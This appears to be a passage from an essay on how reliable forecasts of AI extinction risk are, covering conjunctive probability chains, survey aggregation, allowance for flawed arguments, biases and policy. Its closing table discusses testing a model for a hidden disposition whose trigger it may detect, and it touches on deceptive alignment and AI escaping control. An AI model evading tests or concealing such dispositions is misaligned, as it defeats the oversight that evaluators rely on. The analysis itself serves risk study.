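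Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 2023 estimate of a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043 multiplies the probabilities of ten steps. The steps cover software, hardware and political or social obstacles, and their probabilities range from 16% to 95%. The result would be the same if every step had a probability of about 58%, and would rise to about 10% if every step had 79%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that a result above 10% would require unreasonably high probabilities.

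Critics object that the steps are correlated. Suppose progress in AI is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each of ten steps has a 90% chance if it is easy and a 30% chance if it is hard. Any single step then has a 60% chance. But the probability of all ten is

½ × 0.9<sup>10</sup> + ½ × 0.3<sup>10</sup> ≈ 17.4%,

not 0.6%. A forecaster who conditions properly gets the same result, because each success is evidence that progress is easy. The first step gets 60%, the second 75%, the third 84%, the fourth 88%, and the later ones close to 90%.

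In a forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the paper's defenders replied that they had already allowed for correlation, because their 46% probability of a massive expansion of chip and power production was conditional on earlier steps and their unconditional figure would have been much lower. This answers the charge of a mathematical mistake, but it doesn't show that they raised the later probabilities enough. A person who imagines several doubtful things all coming true should also question the beliefs that made them seem doubtful, and most people find this hard.

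In 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. As titotal recounts, Silver assumed Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, which gives about 1.6%. Silver later accepted that his estimate had been far too low. He probably overlooked that a candidate who survives the early stages is likely to be stronger than he first appeared.

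Another objection is that a chain covers only one route to an outcome. A commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* called its argument "unnecessarily conjunctive". He expected AI to become transformative long before it could learn as quickly as people do, so he saw no need for a step about fast learning. If a route outside the chain has a 5% probability, the outcome's probability is at least 5%, however small the product of the chain's steps.

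*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that adding up routes to an outcome can just as easily exaggerate its probability. Ten independent routes to disaster give a 40% chance of at least one occurring if each has a 5% chance, but 9.6% if each has a 1% chance.

One useful check is to build a chain for the opposite outcome. Someone could argue that extinction requires ten failures, each with a 60% chance, and so has a probability of about 0.6%, while someone else could argue that survival requires ten successes with the same odds and reach 0.6% for survival. The two probabilities must add up to 100%, so at least one of the chains is badly wrong.

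### Uncertainty about each step

The economist Alex Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, examined what happens when the probability of each step is uncertain. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about six steps leading from the invention of AGI to a catastrophe in which it escapes control. The average answers ranged from 57% to 97%, and multiplying them gives 18.7%. Bates then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts by picking one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplying the six. About half of these forecasts were below 3%, and their geometric mean was 1.6%, which Bates offers as the best estimate of the risk.

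The spread of the forecasts is informative. But if they represent possible worlds with different levels of risk, as Bates interprets them, the right credence is their ordinary mean, as with any unknown chance, rather than 1.6%. When the answers are drawn independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, so the expected average is still 18.7%. About 5% of the forecasts give a risk of 50% or more, and these raise the average considerably.

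Geometric averaging can be a reasonable way to combine different people's opinions, but that needs a separate argument. The random draws also mix different people's answers, which removes any correlation between one person's answers to different steps. Bates acknowledges this weakness. If people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others, the proper average is higher than 18.7%. When the survey asked directly for the overall probability, the average answer was 23.2%.

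The method is more useful for showing which steps most affect the total. According to Bates, the most informative question was whether a misaligned AI's power would grow until it permanently disempowered humanity. Self-described experts gave this step a probability of 76% on average, compared with 57% for the whole sample, and the difference explained most of the gap between the two groups' overall estimates. The arguments about containing such a system are therefore the best place to start when judging the total.

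### When the argument itself is wrong

A calculation gives the probability of an outcome if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include the possibility that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose someone calculates a risk of one in a million. The argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 5% if it is. The overall risk is

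0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005,

or 0.05%, about 500 times the calculated figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so a more precise version of the original calculation would be of little help.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where mistakes can be fatal, about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error.

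The argument behind an estimate can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because physicists did not yet know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

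Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis put the risk from an American collider below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with around 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one. The legal paper *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup> for a disaster at a later collider. Whatever the true risk, nobody's reasoning is reliable enough on its own to justify that figure.

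After the collider had run for five years, scientists found a flaw in the first analysis. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without considering that nobody would be left to observe its destruction. But the corrected risk estimate was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original, so a flawed safety argument does not necessarily mean there is danger.

Doubt about an argument raises very low estimates, lowers very high ones and hardly changes those in the middle. If an argument for a 99% chance of catastrophe has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 20% if it is flawed, the overall estimate falls to 91%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of 0.4% for transformative AGI by 2043 is more sensitive to such doubt. If the probability would be 30% were their argument flawed, their claim of "under 1%" holds only if they are at least about 98% sure that the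 argument is sound.

Some small probabilities stay small even after allowing for the chance that the argument behind them is wrong. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of a lottery. The draw might be rigged, but that possibility does not change a ticket holder's chance of winning unless there is reason to think someone rigged it for them. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about dropping a pencil, which seems no more likely to end the world than holding on to it.

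Independent arguments also help, because if two of them each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.01%. The main safety study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used this strategy. It argued that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge that would make them easier to stop, and that black holes capable of consuming the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

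Narayanan and Kapoor reply that allowing for model error turns any forecast into a guess, because no model can give the probability that it is itself wrong. They are largely right about the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use for it. But past error rates give some guidance about how often arguments fail. Leaving out the allowance is a worse guess, because it sets the chance of a mistake at zero.

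### Alleged biases in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published figures for D are too high, partly because of who produces them. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that a high estimate has become a sign of commitment in AI safety circles.

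Bates's survey found the expected difference. The 14 self-described experts gave an average probability of 39.1%, which implies about 15% for the other 28 respondents. Bates attributes this to selection, since only people who find AI very worrying would spend the time to become experts. But the same gap would appear if studying the subject gave people good reasons to worry. Asking people before and after they study it would help distinguish these explanations. The adversarial collaboration came close to doing this, and its sceptics barely changed their estimates after a median of 80 hours, which is some evidence for selection. However, they were chosen because they were sceptics, so other newcomers might have reacted differently.

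The claim about forecasters has less support. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave D only 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. These figures could still be too high, but a group drawn together by worry about AI would probably have given higher ones. Nobody seems to have measured whether people in AI safety raise their estimates to fit in. There is slight evidence against it. *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* and Bates's entry both won prizes in the 2023 essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk.

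Commercial interest could push estimates either way. A company may want the public to think its products are safe. But an editorial in *Nature*, which Price (2023) criticises in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, claimed that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Both motives are plausible, but neither has a measured effect on anyone's figure for D.

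Spaceflight provides much better evidence. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's management aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. On the eve of the launch, engineers at the company that supplied the boosters warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. Managers overruled them after NASA officials objected to a delay. Of the 135 shuttle missions flown, two ended in the loss of the shuttle, or about 1 in 68. The case shows how badly an organisation with a schedule to keep can underestimate a risk. That AI companies do the same is conjecture.

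Other psychological explanations are also conjectures when applied to AI. titotal lists normalcy bias, the assumption that the future will resemble the past, which leads people to ignore the threat of natural disasters. People may also avoid distressing information, or hesitate to name an outcome that sounds like science fiction. Each of these would lower estimates of D. Modesty could raise them, because someone who knows little about a risk may say 5%. For an eruption of the Yellowstone supervolcano within 50 years, that would be about 700 times too high. Researchers have observed many such biases in other settings, but nobody can calculate their combined effect on D and correct for it.

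Narayanan and Kapoor mention possible reasons for underestimation but set them aside, because advocates of restrictive policies rely on high estimates and therefore have to defend them. That may be a fair rule about who has to justify a policy, but finding out whether the estimates are too high requires looking for errors in both directions.

### Numbers as grounds for coercion

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to using forecasts of D to restrict people, but not to making them as academic work or using them to guide private decisions. They argue that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops companies from openly releasing AI models, it owes the people who would have benefited an explanation they could accept, and a forecaster's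 intuition does not provide one. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

One defender of forecasting replied that a phrase such as "negligible risk" already contains an estimate, but in a form that nobody can score. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk also contains an estimate. A reader of their essay argued that if the probabilities are too uncertain to justify restrictions, they are also too uncertain to show that restrictions are unnecessary. The reader added that a good policy should also work if the risk is high.

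The defender thought forecasts help governments most by identifying warning signs and tracking change. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, commentators disagreed about whether it would. The combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% two weeks before the invasion. This is a good argument for forecasting AI incidents and abilities over the next year or two, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support. It is a weaker argument for forecasting D, which has no warning sign, like troops gathering at a border, that everyone would interpret in the same way.

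Price uses the *Challenger* disaster to argue that a lack of objective probabilities does not justify ignoring a warning. The engineers had no large set of trials either, and he considers objectivity a matter of degree. When doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with imprecise and disputed expert judgements. He also thinks the burden of proof falls mainly on those who dismiss the risk, because a mistaken dismissal could kill everyone. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

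The comparison has limits, some of which Price acknowledges. The *Challenger* engineers had designed the part they were worried about, and they were predicting the failure of an existing machine under known conditions. Waiting for warmer weather would also have meant giving up far less than halting AI development would. Critics of the principle worry that it would prohibit almost anything if someone imagined a large enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. But Narayanan and Kapoor dispute whether those claims deserve belief.

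Their positions are closer than they look, because Price mainly defends taking a risk seriously and Narayanan and Kapoor mainly oppose coercion. Price borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Research, monitoring and preparation for accidents are like the emergency room, and a disputed estimate can be enough to justify them. A ban on AI development is like the court because it restricts people, and like the emergency room because missing a real danger could do great harm. A probability can't determine how to weigh those two considerations. A government that wants to defend a ban should at least publish the reasoning behind its estimate, so that people can challenge the assumptions as well as the number.

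### The four examples

The table shows how the tests apply to a 90% success rate for the model in A, any estimate of the probability that the model in B has a hidden disposition, the 2022 forecasts for C, and the published figures for D.

| Test | A: the next task | B: a hidden disposition | C: Olympiad gold by 2025 | D: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined event | Yes, once someone specifies the kind of task | Only if the tester specifies the behaviour and how often it must occur | Yes | Mostly, though people could dispute whether AI was the cause |
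| Starting point | Barely matters after 1,000 trials | Matters greatly, since 2% and 50% lead to different answers after the same tests | Matters, but past progress on benchmarks narrows the choice | Changes the answer by a factor of 1,000 or more |
| Coherence | Rates for each type of task must average to 90% | A thousand possible dispositions cannot all get 50% | Probabilities for separate years must add up | The figure cannot exceed the same person's figure for extinction from all causes |
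| Sensitivity | Depends on the type of task, such as 60% for browser tasks | Depends on how likely a test is to find the trigger | Depends on the pace of progress in language models | Depends on how hard it is to control advanced AI |
| Evidence named in advance | The next hundred results | A search that could find the trigger | Results from the next contests | A few possible warning signs, but people disagree about what some would mean |
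| Allowance for error | New tools or users could change the rate | The tests may miss the trigger, or the model may detect them | A new method could speed up progress | Essential for figures near 0% or 100% |
| Record | Yes, for this model on similar tasks | Only for tests of models with known triggers | Yes, and AI progress exceeded most 2022 forecasts | None |
| No gain from the answer | An independent tester can provide this | The developer gains from a clean result | Largely, if prizes reward accuracy | People allege interests on both sides, and nobody has measured their effect |
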